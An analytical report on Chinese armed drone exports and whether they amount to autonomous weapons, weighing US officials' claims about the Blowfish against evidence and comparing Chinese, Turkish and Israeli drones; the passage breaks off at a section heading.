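# Chinese armed drone exports and the spread of autonomous weapons

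## What did US officials claim, and does the Blowfish drone bear it out?

An armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries and releases weapons and can fly back to base. By 2018 China had exported armed drones to countries in Asia, Africa and the Middle East. A crew on the ground steers most armed drones by radio and decides what they shoot at. An autonomous weapon, once somebody has switched it on, can pick out targets and attack them with no further decision by a person.

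On November 5, 2019, Mark Esper, then the US Secretary of Defense, said in a speech on artificial intelligence that China was exporting advanced military drones to the Middle East and that Chinese companies were selling drones advertised as fully autonomous, including in carrying out lethal strikes. If both claims are true of the same aircraft, China's arms trade is spreading weapons that can choose whom to attack without human control. Most of the public evidence for the second claim concerns one small helicopter, the Blowfish, and comes from one sentence on its manufacturer's website.

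### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Governments have never agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and China has argued at the United Nations for a very narrow one. The American definition is the natural one for judging Esper's claim, since he ran the department that wrote it. The Pentagon first issued its policy, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The 2023 text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that a supervisor can stop in mid-attack still meets this definition, because the supervisor did not choose the target.

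Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on whether the operator or the machine selects the target, meaning the particular person, vehicle or radar to be attacked. The Pentagon classes a weapon as "semi-autonomous" if it attacks only what an operator has selected, even if the machine finds, identifies and tracks possible targets, points them out to the operator, ranks the ones the operator has chosen, times the shot and steers the missile. Esper gave an example in the questions after his speech. He imagined a tank whose AI scans the horizon, sorts civilian trucks from enemy vehicles within milliseconds, works out which is the most immediate threat and aims the gun at it. Then, he said, "the man in the loop" decides whether to pull the trigger. Because a person makes that decision, the tank is not an autonomous weapon, although nearly everything else in it is automatic.

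An operator who chooses a particular formation of enemy tanks has selected a target, but one who chooses only a model of tank has not. If an officer tells a drone to destroy any tank of a given type within ten kilometers, the drone selects the targets and is therefore acting as an autonomous weapon.

A drone can take off, navigate, fly in formation and land automatically while a person makes every decision to fire, so these abilities don't show who selects the targets. Sales literature and news reports often use the word "autonomous" for both automatic flight and automatic target selection.

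The definitions above come from the January 2023 version of the directive and may change. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to warn against a rapid revision that would shorten testing or weaken human judgment over the use of force. The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, which also argues that people routinely conflate the directive's categories.

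### Esper's two sentences

Esper was speaking at a public conference of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up. He made the two claims in consecutive sentences, according to the Pentagon's transcript, *Remarks by Secretary Esper at National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. He first said that China's government was exporting "some of the most advanced military aerial drones" to buyers in the Middle East and preparing to export stealth drones. He then added that Chinese weapons manufacturers were selling drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy", including the ability to carry out lethal targeted strikes.

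The two sentences differ in ways that are easy to miss by ear. In the first, Esper asserted flatly that the government was exporting drones, and he gave a destination. In the second, he described companies as the sellers, gave no destination, and reported what they tell their customers. He named no company, model or buyer in either sentence, and he moved straight on to surveillance in Xinjiang.

The news site Defense One merged the two claims the same day. Under the headline *SecDef: China Is Exporting Killer Robots to the Mideast*, it reported that China was exporting to the Middle East drones "that it advertises as having lethal autonomy". Esper had mentioned the Middle East in his first sentence and lethal autonomy in his second, and he had attributed the advertising to companies, not to China. Defense One added that no senior defense official had previously acknowledged Chinese sales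 of drones that could kill with little or no human oversight, but Esper had acknowledged only the advertising. A paragraph later, it did quote both of his sentences in full. Esper had given no example, so Defense One offered the Blowfish A3, a helicopter drone with a machine gun, from the Chinese company Ziyan.

Breaking Defense's *China Seeks AI Without Limits, Ethics* was more careful. It said Chinese companies "claim" their drones can carry out lethal strikes autonomously, and noted that Esper had "clearly stressed the word 'advertised'", which suggested he was somewhat skeptical that the products were as capable as their makers said. It also noted that the State Department official in charge of American arms exports had recently given a damning review of Chinese weapons. But the summary under the headline said without qualification that Beijing was using AI "to develop and export autonomous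 weapons".

Breaking Defense also contrasted the Chinese drones with the human oversight the American military insists on. The Pentagon's directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and for most autonomous weapons it also requires senior officials' approval before formal development and again before fielding. But the Pentagon does not forbid autonomous weapons, and its directive does not require a person to approve each shot.

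### Where the claim came from

On February 6, 2019, nine months before the speech, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, published Gregory Allen's report *Understanding China's AI Strategy*. Allen had made four trips to China in the second half of 2018 and talked with officials, military researchers and executives. Large parts of Esper's passage on China parallel the report.

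Allen wrote that China's government was already exporting many of its "most advanced military aerial drones" to Middle Eastern countries, and that it would export its next generation of stealth drones when those were available. Two points later, he wrote that "Chinese weapons manufacturers already are selling armed drones" with significant combat autonomy. Esper made the same points in the same order, with the same subjects and much the same verbs. Both men said China hoped to "leapfrog" American technology, and both quoted the same remark by Xi Jinping about marching in the front ranks of AI research. Allen wrote that China was investing in "low-cost, long-range, autonomous, and unmanned submarines" as a cheap way to threaten American aircraft carriers. Esper used the same four adjectives in the same order and called the submarines a cost-effective counter to American naval power.

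The most likely explanation is that whoever drafted the speech consulted Allen's report. This is an inference from the wording, since Esper did not cite Allen. The Xi quotation is weak evidence, because anyone could have taken it from the published translation that Allen used. The overlap on submarines is harder to explain as coincidence. Allen's job also makes it more plausible that the drafter knew his report. By November 2019 he was chief of strategy and communications at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which Esper mentioned in the speech.

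If the inference is right, Esper and Allen amount to a single source. Readers might reasonably count them as two, because a defense secretary's statement sounds as if it rests on intelligence work. The Pentagon may have had secret information that pointed the same way, but the speech contains no hint of it, and "advertised" would be an odd word for something US intelligence had confirmed.

Esper may have borrowed the claim from Allen, but his "full autonomy" is stronger than Allen's "significant amounts of combat autonomy". In another respect Esper's claim is weaker and closer to the evidence, because he said only that the drones were advertised as autonomous. Allen had presented the autonomy as fact, and wrote in a heading that China "already exports armed autonomous platforms". Esper also left out Allen's caveat that many drones of the current generation are "primarily remotely operated",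 and that Chinese officials expected more autonomy in the future.

Allen's only evidence on combat autonomy was one product, the Blowfish A2. He cited Ziyan's website for the drone's abilities and a story by the news agency AFP for its buyers. The story, Ehret's *China steps up drone race with stealth aircraft* (2018), came from that November's air show in Zhuhai, in southern China.

At Ziyan's stand, Wu Xiaozhen, the company's overseas project director, handed out a brochure showing its star product, the Blowfish, a helicopter drone 62 centimeters tall with Kevlar armor. "We can add an AK-47 or a machine gun", she told Ehret, and said the company would install whatever weapon the customer wanted. Ehret reported that Abu Dhabi was already a customer and that Saudi Arabia and Pakistan were discussing purchases. His story supports the claim that Ziyan had foreign customers for a drone that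 can carry a gun, but he wrote nothing about the Blowfish's autonomy, so the story is not evidence of whether the drone selects its own targets.

Ehret's story also supports slightly less than Allen claimed. Allen's CNAS report turned the line "Abu Dhabi is already a customer" into a sale of the Blowfish A2 to the United Arab Emirates. That is the natural reading, but Ehret gave no contract, quantity or delivery date. The weapon was also an optional extra, so the Emirates may not have bought an armed version.

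In the web version of his report, Allen dates the Saudi and Pakistani negotiations to "November 2019", nine months after the report came out. The AFP story he cites is from November 9, 2018, so the year is almost certainly a slip. (The notes contain what looks like the same slip, a Hoover Institution essay dated October 29, 2019.) Because Esper gave his speech in November 2019, a reader who sees both dates could easily suppose that Ziyan was closing deals that same month. Defense One, citing Allen, reported in November 2019 that Ziyan "is negotiating" with both governments, but that news was a year old and its only visible source was a conversation at a trade stand.

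### What Ziyan's sentence covers

Ziyan wrote on its website, as Allen quoted it in early 2019, that the 38-kilogram Blowfish A2 "autonomously performs more complex combat missions", such as "fixed-point timing detection, fixed-range reconnaissance, and targeted precision strikes". This reads like a stiff translation from Chinese. It plausibly means that the drone can watch a set place at set times, search a set area and hit a given target accurately.

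The table lists the functions of an armed drone. Its third column gives what Ehret, Allen and Defense One, who brought the Blowfish to public attention, add to the company's own claims.

| Function | Ziyan's sentence | Evidence beyond the company's word | Would automating it make the drone an autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off and landing | No mention | None for this model, though the feature is common on civilian drones | No |
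| Navigation | Implied, since the drone must reach a set place or area | None for this model, though the feature is common on civilian drones | No |
| Swarm formation | No mention | None | No |
| Detection | "Fixed-point timing detection", "fixed-range reconnaissance" | None | No, if an operator then picks the target |
| Target selection | Unclear | None | Yes, if the drone can then attack without further input |
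| Firing | "Targeted precision strikes" | None: the offer of guns came from Ziyan's own manager | Only if the drone also selects the target |

The fifth row decides the matter, and Ziyan's wording is vaguest there. "Targeted" implies that there is a target but doesn't specify who chose it. If an operator marks a truck on a screen and the drone then flies over, keeps its gun on the truck and shoots at the right moment, a salesman could fairly say that it autonomously performs a targeted precision strike. The Pentagon would class that drone as semi-autonomous. The same description would also fit a drone that searches a box the operator has drawn on a map and shoots whatever it recognizes as a person, which would make it an autonomous weapon. The repeated word "fixed" slightly favors the first reading, because somebody has to do the fixing, but the operator also supplies a fixed area in the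 second case. The brochure is also a translation, so the choice of adjective is weak evidence.

Allen quoted the sentence in early 2019 as a description of the Blowfish A2, and Defense One quoted the same words nine months later as a description of the A3. Either Ziyan reused its text unchanged for the new model, or the reporter attached the older model's text to the newer one. In both cases, there is less reason to treat the sentence as a technical specification.

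The public case for the Blowfish as an autonomous weapon rests on the company's marketing. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on China's military technology, concluded in 2020 that nobody could confirm the drone's capabilities beyond what the marketing claimed. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, still made the drone the subject of a case study in 2021, but being the subject of a case study does not confirm the company's claims. The accounts by Ehret, Allen and Defense One document no delivery, no demonstration of the drone choosing a target, and no instance of a Blowfish firing at anything.

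Allen also cited remarks by Zeng Yi, a senior executive at the state-owned arms maker NORINCO, as a sign of where Chinese industry was heading. At a Beijing defense forum in October 2018, Zeng said that "there will be no people fighting" on future battlegrounds and predicted that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025. Defense One merged the two claims, reporting that battlefields would be empty of people "as early as 2025". Zeng's remarks are decent evidence of ambition in the Chinese arms industry, but they were a forecast and did not describe anything a customer could buy.

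### Why the officials could still be right

Doubts about Ziyan's size or technical ability are not a good reason to dismiss the claim, because, as Breaking Defense pointed out, an indiscriminate weapon is much easier to make than a discriminating one. Software that detects an object of roughly human size, shape and body temperature is far simpler than software that can tell a civilian from a fighter. A drone that fires without human approval also needs less equipment, because it can do without the secure, long-range, jam-resistant radio link that a human supervisor would need to watch and approve its strikes.

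The Pentagon's definition strengthens this argument because it contains no standard of accuracy. A weapon that selects its targets badly still counts as autonomous. A small helicopter with a heat-sensing camera, a machine gun and a crude person-detector would qualify, and a competent engineering team could probably have built one in 2019. It would be a terrible weapon for most purposes, but it would appeal to buyers who care little about whom it hits, and people worry most about those buyers.

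The argument shows that Ziyan could have built such a drone, not that it did. The company also had an obvious commercial reason to make its product sound clever.

An outsider can hardly tell by looking whether a drone waits for an operator to choose its target. The camera, gun and airframe may be identical either way, because the difference lies in software, sometimes in a single setting. The Department of Defense accounts for this in its reviews by recognizing weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, and by treating a modified version of an existing non-autonomous weapon as a new case for approval. A buyer could also change the software after delivery. Some classifications depend on how soldiers use the weapon. A missile that finds its target only after launch counts as semi-autonomous if its users follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in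 view when the seeker turns on. If they instead fire it into a crowded area in the hope that it finds a target, the reason for calling it semi-autonomous no longer applies. A 2026 CSIS analysis argues that the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system, whatever aircraft delivers the explosive.

Ziyan's critics cannot show that the Blowfish selects its own targets, but the company's silence on the point is not evidence that a person selects them. Useful evidence would include an operator's manual, particularly its instructions on what the operator must do before the gun fires, the technical terms of a sales contract, or the log of a test in which the drone attacked with its radio link switched off. The published accounts that made the Blowfish famous contain none of these.

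## Which armed drones has China exported, and who decides when they fire?

The Blowfish is unusual among China's drone exports. Most of the armed drones that foreign forces have bought from China are fixed-wing, propeller-driven aircraft about the size of a light plane, and two state-owned companies make them. The Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC) builds the Wing Loong series, and the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC) builds the CH series, also called Rainbow or Caihong.

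### The main models

Drones in both families circle for hours, watch the ground through a camera, and occasionally fire a small guided missile. The figures in the table come from Madhavan's *The Sky's the Limit*, published in April 2025 by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank.

| Model | Wingspan | Maximum take-off weight | Payload | Endurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing Loong I | 14 m | 1,100 kg | 200 kg | 20 hours |
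| Wing Loong II | 20.5 m | 4,200 kg | 480 kg | 32 hours |
| CH-3 | 8 m | 640 kg | 80 kg | 12 hours |
| CH-4B | 18 m | 1,330 kg | 345 kg | 40 hours |

CASC also makes the larger CH-5, on which it based its newest export model, the CH-9.

Chinese drones are cheap, though perhaps less so than people often say. Madhavan estimates that a CH-4 or a Wing Loong II costs $1–2 million, compared with $16 million for the American Reaper. But in *Chinese drones hailed in global market as 'sharp' weapon against terrorism* (Zhao, 2025), an executive at the CASC academy that makes the CH series said it had sold more than 200 combat drones abroad and earned about $2 billion, which comes to roughly $10 million per drone. The most likely explanation for the gap is that customers also pay for ground stations, missiles, training and spare parts.

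### How a strike works

To destroy a parked truck, the crew of a Wing Loong I works from a ground-control station that may be hundreds of kilometers from the drone. The crew enters a route, and the autopilot flies it. When the drone is beyond direct radio range, a satellite relays the crew's commands and the drone's video.

An operator aims the drone's daylight and infrared camera at the search area and watches the video. When the truck appears, the operator decides, often with a commander's approval, that it is the target and marks it on the screen. Software can then keep the camera on the truck while the drone circles.

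The operator then turns on a laser designator, which puts an invisible spot of light on the truck. The drone's computer can calculate when the missile is within range, but a person gives the command to fire. The missile's seeker detects laser light reflected from the spot and steers the missile toward it. If a child walks up to the truck while the missile is in the air, the operator may still have time to move the spot to empty ground.

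The machine therefore flies, tracks and steers, but a drone used this way is not an autonomous weapon, because a person selects the target and fires.

The Wing Loong I's equipment fits this account. *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy* (Barrie, Ebert and colleagues, 2021), a study from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, lists a camera, a laser designator and air-to-surface munitions for the drone. This doesn't prove that a person is in charge, since software could in principle aim the laser too. But a long-range video link would be an expensive addition to a drone that didn't need a crew.

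During the Libyan civil war, forces fighting Wing Loong drones tried to jam their communications links, Barrie and colleagues report. Jamming would do little to stop a drone that could finish its attack without an operator.

### How many drones, and who bought them

Most published counts go back to one database, kept by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

| Period | Armed drones | Recipients | What the number covers |
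|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–13 | 10 | 2 | Exports |
| 2014–18 | 153 | 13 | Exports |
| Decade to January 2023 | 282 | 17 | Deliveries |
| Up to 2024 | 415 | 17, plus Ethiopia | Orders |

The National Interest quotes the first two rows from SIPRI, and the Indian newspaper DT Next reports the third. The last row is the sum of the country figures Madhavan took from the database. The best figure is probably 282 drones to 17 countries, because it counts aircraft that SIPRI believes arrived.

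Much of the disagreement between counts comes from mixing orders with deliveries. Janes (2020), the defense publisher, counted at least 14 countries that had "ordered or taken delivery" of Chinese armed drones, so its count could include countries that had not yet received any. Madhavan writes that China has exported "over 200" armed drones, but the orders in her table add up to about twice that.

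Production abroad makes the count even less certain. Pakistan has the largest entry in the table, with 103 drones. In 2018 the Pakistan Air Force announced that Pakistan and AVIC would jointly build 48 Wing Loong IIs, but neither side has publicly acknowledged the deal since. If the 103 includes those 48, nearly half of the drones listed for Pakistan may never have been built.

Some totals for Chinese drone exports include unarmed drones. CSIS's *Drone Transfers Data* lists 181 Chinese drones exported between 2008 and 2018, of which 163 could carry out strikes. *China's Increasing Global Drone Footprint*, from the Indian defense institute MP-IDSA, gives the same numbers as 181 combat drones *and* 163 strike-capable ones, so a reader could mistakenly add them and get 344.

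Secrecy accounts for other gaps. Madhavan gives about 18 buyers in her summary but 17, from SIPRI, in her text. The extra country appears to be Ethiopia, which has used Chinese drones in war, although the details of the transfers are unknown. Morocco is missing from her table, but Gosselin-Malo names it as a Wing Loong operator in *China’s new maritime combat drone poised for global success* (2026). The widest gap concerns Saudi Arabia. Madhavan's table lists 85 drones, but Saudi media put the purchase at 300 for about $10 billion, according to AIN's *Saudi Arabia Buying and Building Chinese Armed Drones* (2017).

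The ranking of the leading buyers has changed over time. Through 2018, according to CSIS, the United Arab Emirates took 22.1 percent of China's drone exports (about 40 aircraft), Saudi Arabia 19.3 percent (about 35), Egypt 15.5 percent (about 28) and Pakistan 13.8 percent (about 25). In Madhavan's later count of orders, Pakistan comes first, followed by Saudi Arabia with 85, the Emirates with 50 and Egypt with 42.

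Esper therefore had good grounds in 2019 for saying that China was exporting armed drones to the Middle East. The region has since become a much smaller customer for Chinese weapons in general. In SIPRI's annual summary, *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025*, George, Djokic and colleagues (2026) find that 77 percent of China's arms exports in 2021–25 went to Asia and Oceania, 13 percent to Africa and 6.8 percent to Serbia. That leaves about 3 percent for all other buyers, including the Gulf states. These figures cover all major arms, so they are only indirect evidence about drones. Demand may also be recovering. Al-Monitor's *How Iran war is giving China an opening in Gulf drone market* (2026) describes growing Gulf interest in Chinese systems since Iran began attacking its neighbors.

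Some customers assemble the aircraft themselves. The CASC academy has delivered final assembly lines to two foreign countries. Its executive told Zhao that both lines "are still running" but did not name the countries. Saudi Arabia is probably one of them, since AIN reported plans in 2017 to build Chinese drones there. A bigger Saudi project is much less certain. Defence Security Asia's *China–Saudi $5 Billion Wing Loong-3 Drone Factory Deal Signals Major Shift* (2026) found no official confirmation from either government as of March 8, 2026.

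These numbers measure the spread of armed drones, not of autonomous weapons. SIPRI describes the aircraft in its count as "remotely controlled".

### In combat

In 2015 Iraq struck Islamic State in Ramadi with CH-4 drones and published the video. The Wire China's *The Drone Dealer* (2021) treats the attack as the first successful combat use of a Chinese-made armed drone. No investigation has found that any of Iraq's CH-4s selected its own target.

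The CH-4s were hard to keep flying. In 2019 the US inspector general overseeing the campaign against Islamic State reported that maintenance problems had left only one of Iraq's more than ten CH-4s fully mission capable. CASC's executive describes much better performance, including one CH-4 in another Middle Eastern country that flew more than 3,000 hours. Both accounts could be true, because even a well-built aircraft needs trained mechanics and spare parts. The inspector general's report is better evidence of whether a customer can rely on its fleet.

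Libya is the best-documented case. The Emirates flew Wing Loongs from Al-Khadim air base to support the Libyan National Army, which was fighting the government in Tripoli. Barrie and colleagues date the first recorded use to the 2018 battle for the port of Derna. By the end of 2019 the United Nations had attributed more than 800 drone attacks to the Libyan National Army's side, and the strikes on Tripoli killed and wounded civilians. The same side lost at least ten Wing Loongs during the war.

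The Debrief reports that 26 cadets died at their military academy in Tripoli in January 2020, when a Wing Loong II hit it with a Blue Arrow 7 missile. The United Arab Emirates had received 15 drones and 350 of these missiles from China in 2017. No public investigation has found that the drone selected the cadets by itself. The Blue Arrow 7 is laser-guided, which suggests that someone watched the academy on a screen and chose to fire.

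There is less evidence from Yemen. Saudi Arabia has used Chinese armed drones against the Houthis, but Madhavan could not establish which models carried out the strikes. In July 2026 the Houthis said they had shot down a Saudi Wing Loong, according to a report on a Greek defense news site (Σταύρου 2026, *Wing Loong*). None of this is evidence that drones selected their own targets, but there is too little information to rule that out for every strike.

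In Africa, Ethiopia has used the Wing Loong II and the CH-4 against the Tigray People's Liberation Front and other opponents. Madhavan lists five Chinese armed drones among Sudan's orders, but George and colleagues don't include China among the five known suppliers of drones, armored vehicles and transport aircraft to Sudan's armed forces in 2021–25. The army may be flying Chinese drones it bought earlier, or drones that came through another country. Investigators have trouble finding out who supplied the drones in these wars, and they have not reported one that chose its own targets.

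Chinese companies advertise their drones' accuracy. The CASC academy claims that CH drones have flown nearly 12,000 combat sorties and fired more than 2,000 munitions, with a 98.2 percent hit rate. For the Wing Loong series, The Week (2019) relayed a Chinese state-media claim of more than 3,000 rounds fired with over 90 percent accuracy, though some of those firings took place at training sites. Even if both figures are right, a hit rate only measures whether missiles landed where they were aimed, so an accurate strike on a wedding party counts as a hit. The CH figures work out to about one munition for every six sorties, which suggests that the drones spend most of their time watching.

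### Who got armed drones because of China

Before 2011, only the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel had armed drones. China has since sold armed drones to 11 customers, according to DroneXL's (2020) summary of research from the University of Pennsylvania and Texas A&M University.

*Who's Prone to Drone?*, a statistical study by the political scientists Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann, tracked which countries sought and obtained armed drones in each year from 1994 to 2019, and compared the countries' security threats, systems of government and desire for status. Until 2010, being a democracy made no significant difference. From 2011 on, non-democracies were significantly more likely to pursue armed drones. The researchers attribute this mostly to China's willingness to sell to autocracies that other suppliers avoided, and to a lesser extent to autocracies'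 own reasons for wanting the weapons.

This is good evidence that Chinese exports changed who owns armed drones, but weaker evidence of what would have happened without China, since some buyers could have waited for another seller or built their own.

Washington had turned away only some of China's customers. The Emirates are the clearest example. They bought American Predators modified so that they could not carry weapons, and got armed Wing Loongs from China. The United States delivered only 12 combat drones in the decade to January 2023, all to France and the United Kingdom, so almost none of China's customers had an American armed drone. But some of them may never have asked for one. Kazakhstan, which ordered three Chinese drones and was not at war, may simply have wanted something modern and affordable.

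### Esper's stealth forecast

Esper also said in 2019 that China was preparing to export stealth drones. The obvious candidate was CASC's CH-7, a flying wing that the company had shown as a full-scale mock-up at the 2018 Zhuhai air show.

The CH-7 first flew in December 2025, much later than the mock-up implied. Trevithick (2026), in *China's Largest Publicly Disclosed Stealth Flying Wing Showcased At Zhuhai Airshow*, reports that its wingspan grew from 22 meters in 2018 to 26 meters in 2022 and about 27.3 meters now. State media describe the aircraft on its way to the December 2026 show as a flyable prototype, but Trevithick could not confirm this, and he describes exports only as a possibility. According to Zhao (2026), in *Combat drones to star at Zhuhai show*, the CH-7 is a reconnaissance aircraft that will "eventually" carry munitions. Seven years after Esper's speech, it has no known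 foreign buyer and isn't yet armed.

His claim may have come true with a different aircraft, AVIC's Wing Loong-10B. In February 2024 a Chinese export company confirmed to Janes that the aircraft would soon enter service with the Royal Saudi Air Force (Parakala, 2024). Two years later, Chinese state television called it a stealth drone and named Saudi Arabia as its first foreign customer, according to *Wing Loong-10B with diverse missiles at Egypt airshow* (Liang, 2026).

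The word "stealth" is weak evidence here because it comes from the seller's own state media. The technical description in Liang's article mentions altitude, speed, endurance and interchangeable payloads, but gives no measure of how visible the drone is to radar. Esper's forecast therefore remains unproven unless one accepts the Chinese label.

Owners of stealth drones have a stronger reason to want autonomy, because radio transmissions can reveal a drone's position and jamming is heaviest near enemy air defenses. Stealth does not itself make a drone more autonomous. So far, even China's own air force credits people with the shooting. Global Times' *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* (2026) credits two human operators with a first-round hit in the first live-fire strike mission of the GJ-11, a stealth drone that China flies itself.

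### What the newest models can supposedly do alone

The most explicit claim of autonomy is for the CH-9, which weighs up to 5 metric tons at take-off and carries 490 kilograms of weapons. Zhao wrote in a 2025 article that it can "autonomously identify targets and adjust its flight route". A computer can identify a ship as a destroyer without deciding to attack it. CASC has not publicly claimed that the CH-9 chooses what to attack, though a buyer might interpret Zhao's description that way.

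*China’s CH drone family showcases new frontiers at Airshow China 2026* (Deng, 2026), a more recent piece of publicity, describes versions of the CH-9 for maritime work, air-to-air defense and long-range ground attack. It does not mention target selection.

AVIC sells the Wing Loong X as a drone for finding and attacking ships and submarines. A company representative described that role to Rahmat (2026), in *Singapore Airshow 2026*, but AVIC gave no details of the drone's weapons at the show. Neither Rahmat nor Gosselin-Malo reports a claim that the drone selects targets, and Liang reports no such claim for the Wing Loong-10B.

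The weapons these aircraft carry could also be autonomous. The CH-9 can launch loitering munitions, which wait over an area and are destroyed when they strike a target. AVIC displayed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, beside the Wing Loong-10B. If an operator sends such a weapon to search an area for any radar it can find, the weapon selects the target, even though the drone that launched it is remotely controlled.

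A software update could plausibly add target selection to drones that China has already sold. A Wing Loong II already has a camera, laser, missiles and flight computer. It would still need a program that recognizes targets, enough onboard computing power to run it, and permission for that program to fire. Someone would also have to connect the program to the weapon controls and test it, which the manufacturer could do far more easily than most buyers. Deng says the CH-9 can take new sensors and onboard equipment without a new airframe, so larger upgrades are possible too.

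There is no public record of such an update to an exported Wing Loong or CH drone. Most buyers have used theirs against insurgents who can't reliably jam a satellite link, so relying on a ground crew has few drawbacks and lets buyers see what they are about to hit. A buyer facing an enemy with strong electronic warfare would have more reason to ask for an update.

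## Have Turkey and Israel exported more weapon autonomy than China?

Turkey now sells armed drones to more countries than China does, but a crew on the ground chooses the targets for its best-selling model, as one does for China's Wing Loong. Israel has the clearest record of exporting a weapon that selects its own targets, and China was one of the buyers.

### Who sells the most armed drones

According to CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), China, Turkey and the United States made 69 sales of armed drones to 40 countries between 2018 and September 1, 2023. Turkey made 65 percent of them, China 26 percent and the United States 8 percent, or roughly 45, 18 and 6 sales. By contrast, a figure in circulation in 2020 put Chinese companies' share of armed drone sales at over 90 percent.

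The two figures probably count different things. CNAS counts deals, so a contract for three drones counts as much as one for fifty. Its percentages cover only three sellers and leave out Israel and Iran. The 90 percent figure most plausibly counts aircraft delivered in the 2010s. By SIPRI's count, China delivered 96 percent of the armed drones that it and the United States exported in the decade to January 2023. Turkey had barely entered the market by 2020. Qatar ordered six Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones in 2018, and Ukraine received its first in 2019.

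CNAS counts 47 transfers of armed drones by Turkey and 34 by China between 1995 and 2023, according to JNS's *Israel the world leader in kamikaze drone sales, study finds*. Compared with the figures since 2018, these totals imply that almost all of Turkey's sales came after 2017, while nearly half of China's came earlier. CNAS dates the peak of Chinese drone sales to 2014 and says Turkey had taken the lead by 2021. It attributes Turkey's rise to fast deliveries and the good press its drones got from the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Azerbaijan ordered TB2s in June 2020 and was using them in combat that autumn, so soon after the order that Turkish contractors may have been flying them.

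Turkey's lead has since grown. *States operating armed MALE drones*, which the British campaign group Drone Wars UK updated in November 2026, lists 24 countries that have obtained their first armed drones from Turkey since the start of 2021. Eight more that already had armed drones have imported Turkish ones. Its country entries place Chinese armed drones in about 15 countries, with less certain sightings in Sudan and eastern Libya. About ten of those 15 have also ordered or received Turkish drones. The list covers only large reusable drones, not those that destroy themselves in an attack.

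Most of Turkey's new customers bought the TB2, a remotely controlled drone made by Baykar. Poland has 24 and Romania ordered 18. Other owners include Ethiopia, Mali, Niger, Kenya, Pakistan and Kosovo.

### Israel's radar hunter

Israel Aerospace Industries designed the Harpy, a loitering munition, to destroy air-defense radars. Before launch, the crew loads a search area and a library of target radar signals. The Harpy flies to the area and circles while its seeker scans for radar signals. When the seeker detects a matching signal, the drone dives at the source and explodes. Nobody has to approve the attack or know that the drone has found a target.

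The crew chooses a type of radar and an area to search, but not a particular radar, so the Harpy meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. It doesn't need modern AI, because it identifies targets by comparing signals with a stored list. It detects only radar, so it won't misidentify a farmer as a soldier, but it also can't detect that a radar is next to a school.

In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) examined 24 loitering munitions that at least 16 countries had acquired. They note that people often describe the Harpy as an autonomous weapon, whereas manufacturers advertise most other loitering munitions as needing an operator to authorize each strike. They also say it is unclear whether any military has fielded the Harpy in its autonomous mode, so its capabilities are much better documented than its use.

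Known buyers of Israel's Harpy include Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey. China's purchase in the 1990s is the best-documented transfer of weapon autonomy involving China. About a decade later, the United States clashed with Israel over plans to upgrade China's Harpys. In 2017 a Chinese company showed the ASN-301, an anti-radar loitering munition that looks very much like the Harpy, at an arms fair in Abu Dhabi. The resemblance suggests that Chinese engineers copied at least part of the Israeli design.

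The Harop, a later drone from the same Israeli company, adds a camera and a two-way radio link. An operator watches the video, picks the target and can call off the attack, so a Harop used this way is not an autonomous weapon. Some sources also describe a radar-homing mode, in which it would work more like a Harpy. Azerbaijan used Harops in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh.

Israel leads the world in sales of loitering munitions, according to JNS's account of the CNAS data. That ranking is weak evidence of how much weapon autonomy Israel has exported, since most loitering munitions have an operator who approves the strike.

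### Turkey's Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, is a small four-rotor drone that dives into its target and explodes. It became famous because of a few sentences about a battle near Tripoli in March 2020, when Turkey helped forces allied with Libya's UN-backed government drive back the Libyan National Army.

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya described the retreat a year later, in the report accompanying its *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). The panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. It said the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous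 Weapon Systems* reproduces the passage.

The investigators did not clearly report that a robot had killed people on its own initiative, though many readers took this as the first such report. The word "or" means that either a Kargu-2 or an ordinary remotely controlled drone could have made any given attack. In an attack without a data link, an operator could still have locked the drone onto a truck before it completed the attack alone. "Find" does suggest that the drone searched for its own target, but it describes a capability rather than a particular attack. The investigators also wrote that the retreating forces suffered significant casualties while both kinds of drone harassed them, but ICRC and Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) both point out that they did not say outright that the autonomous weapons had killed anyone.

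STM denied that its Kargu drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. But the company itself described the Kargu as using machine learning "to select and engage targets", according to The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time without being instructed*. STM had a commercial motive to claim autonomy and a diplomatic motive to deny it, so neither statement is strong evidence without access to the software.

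The case for the Kargu-2 is nevertheless stronger than the case for the Blowfish. UN investigators, not just a manufacturer, described it as autonomous, and they thought it had probably been used in a war.

### Chinese loitering munitions

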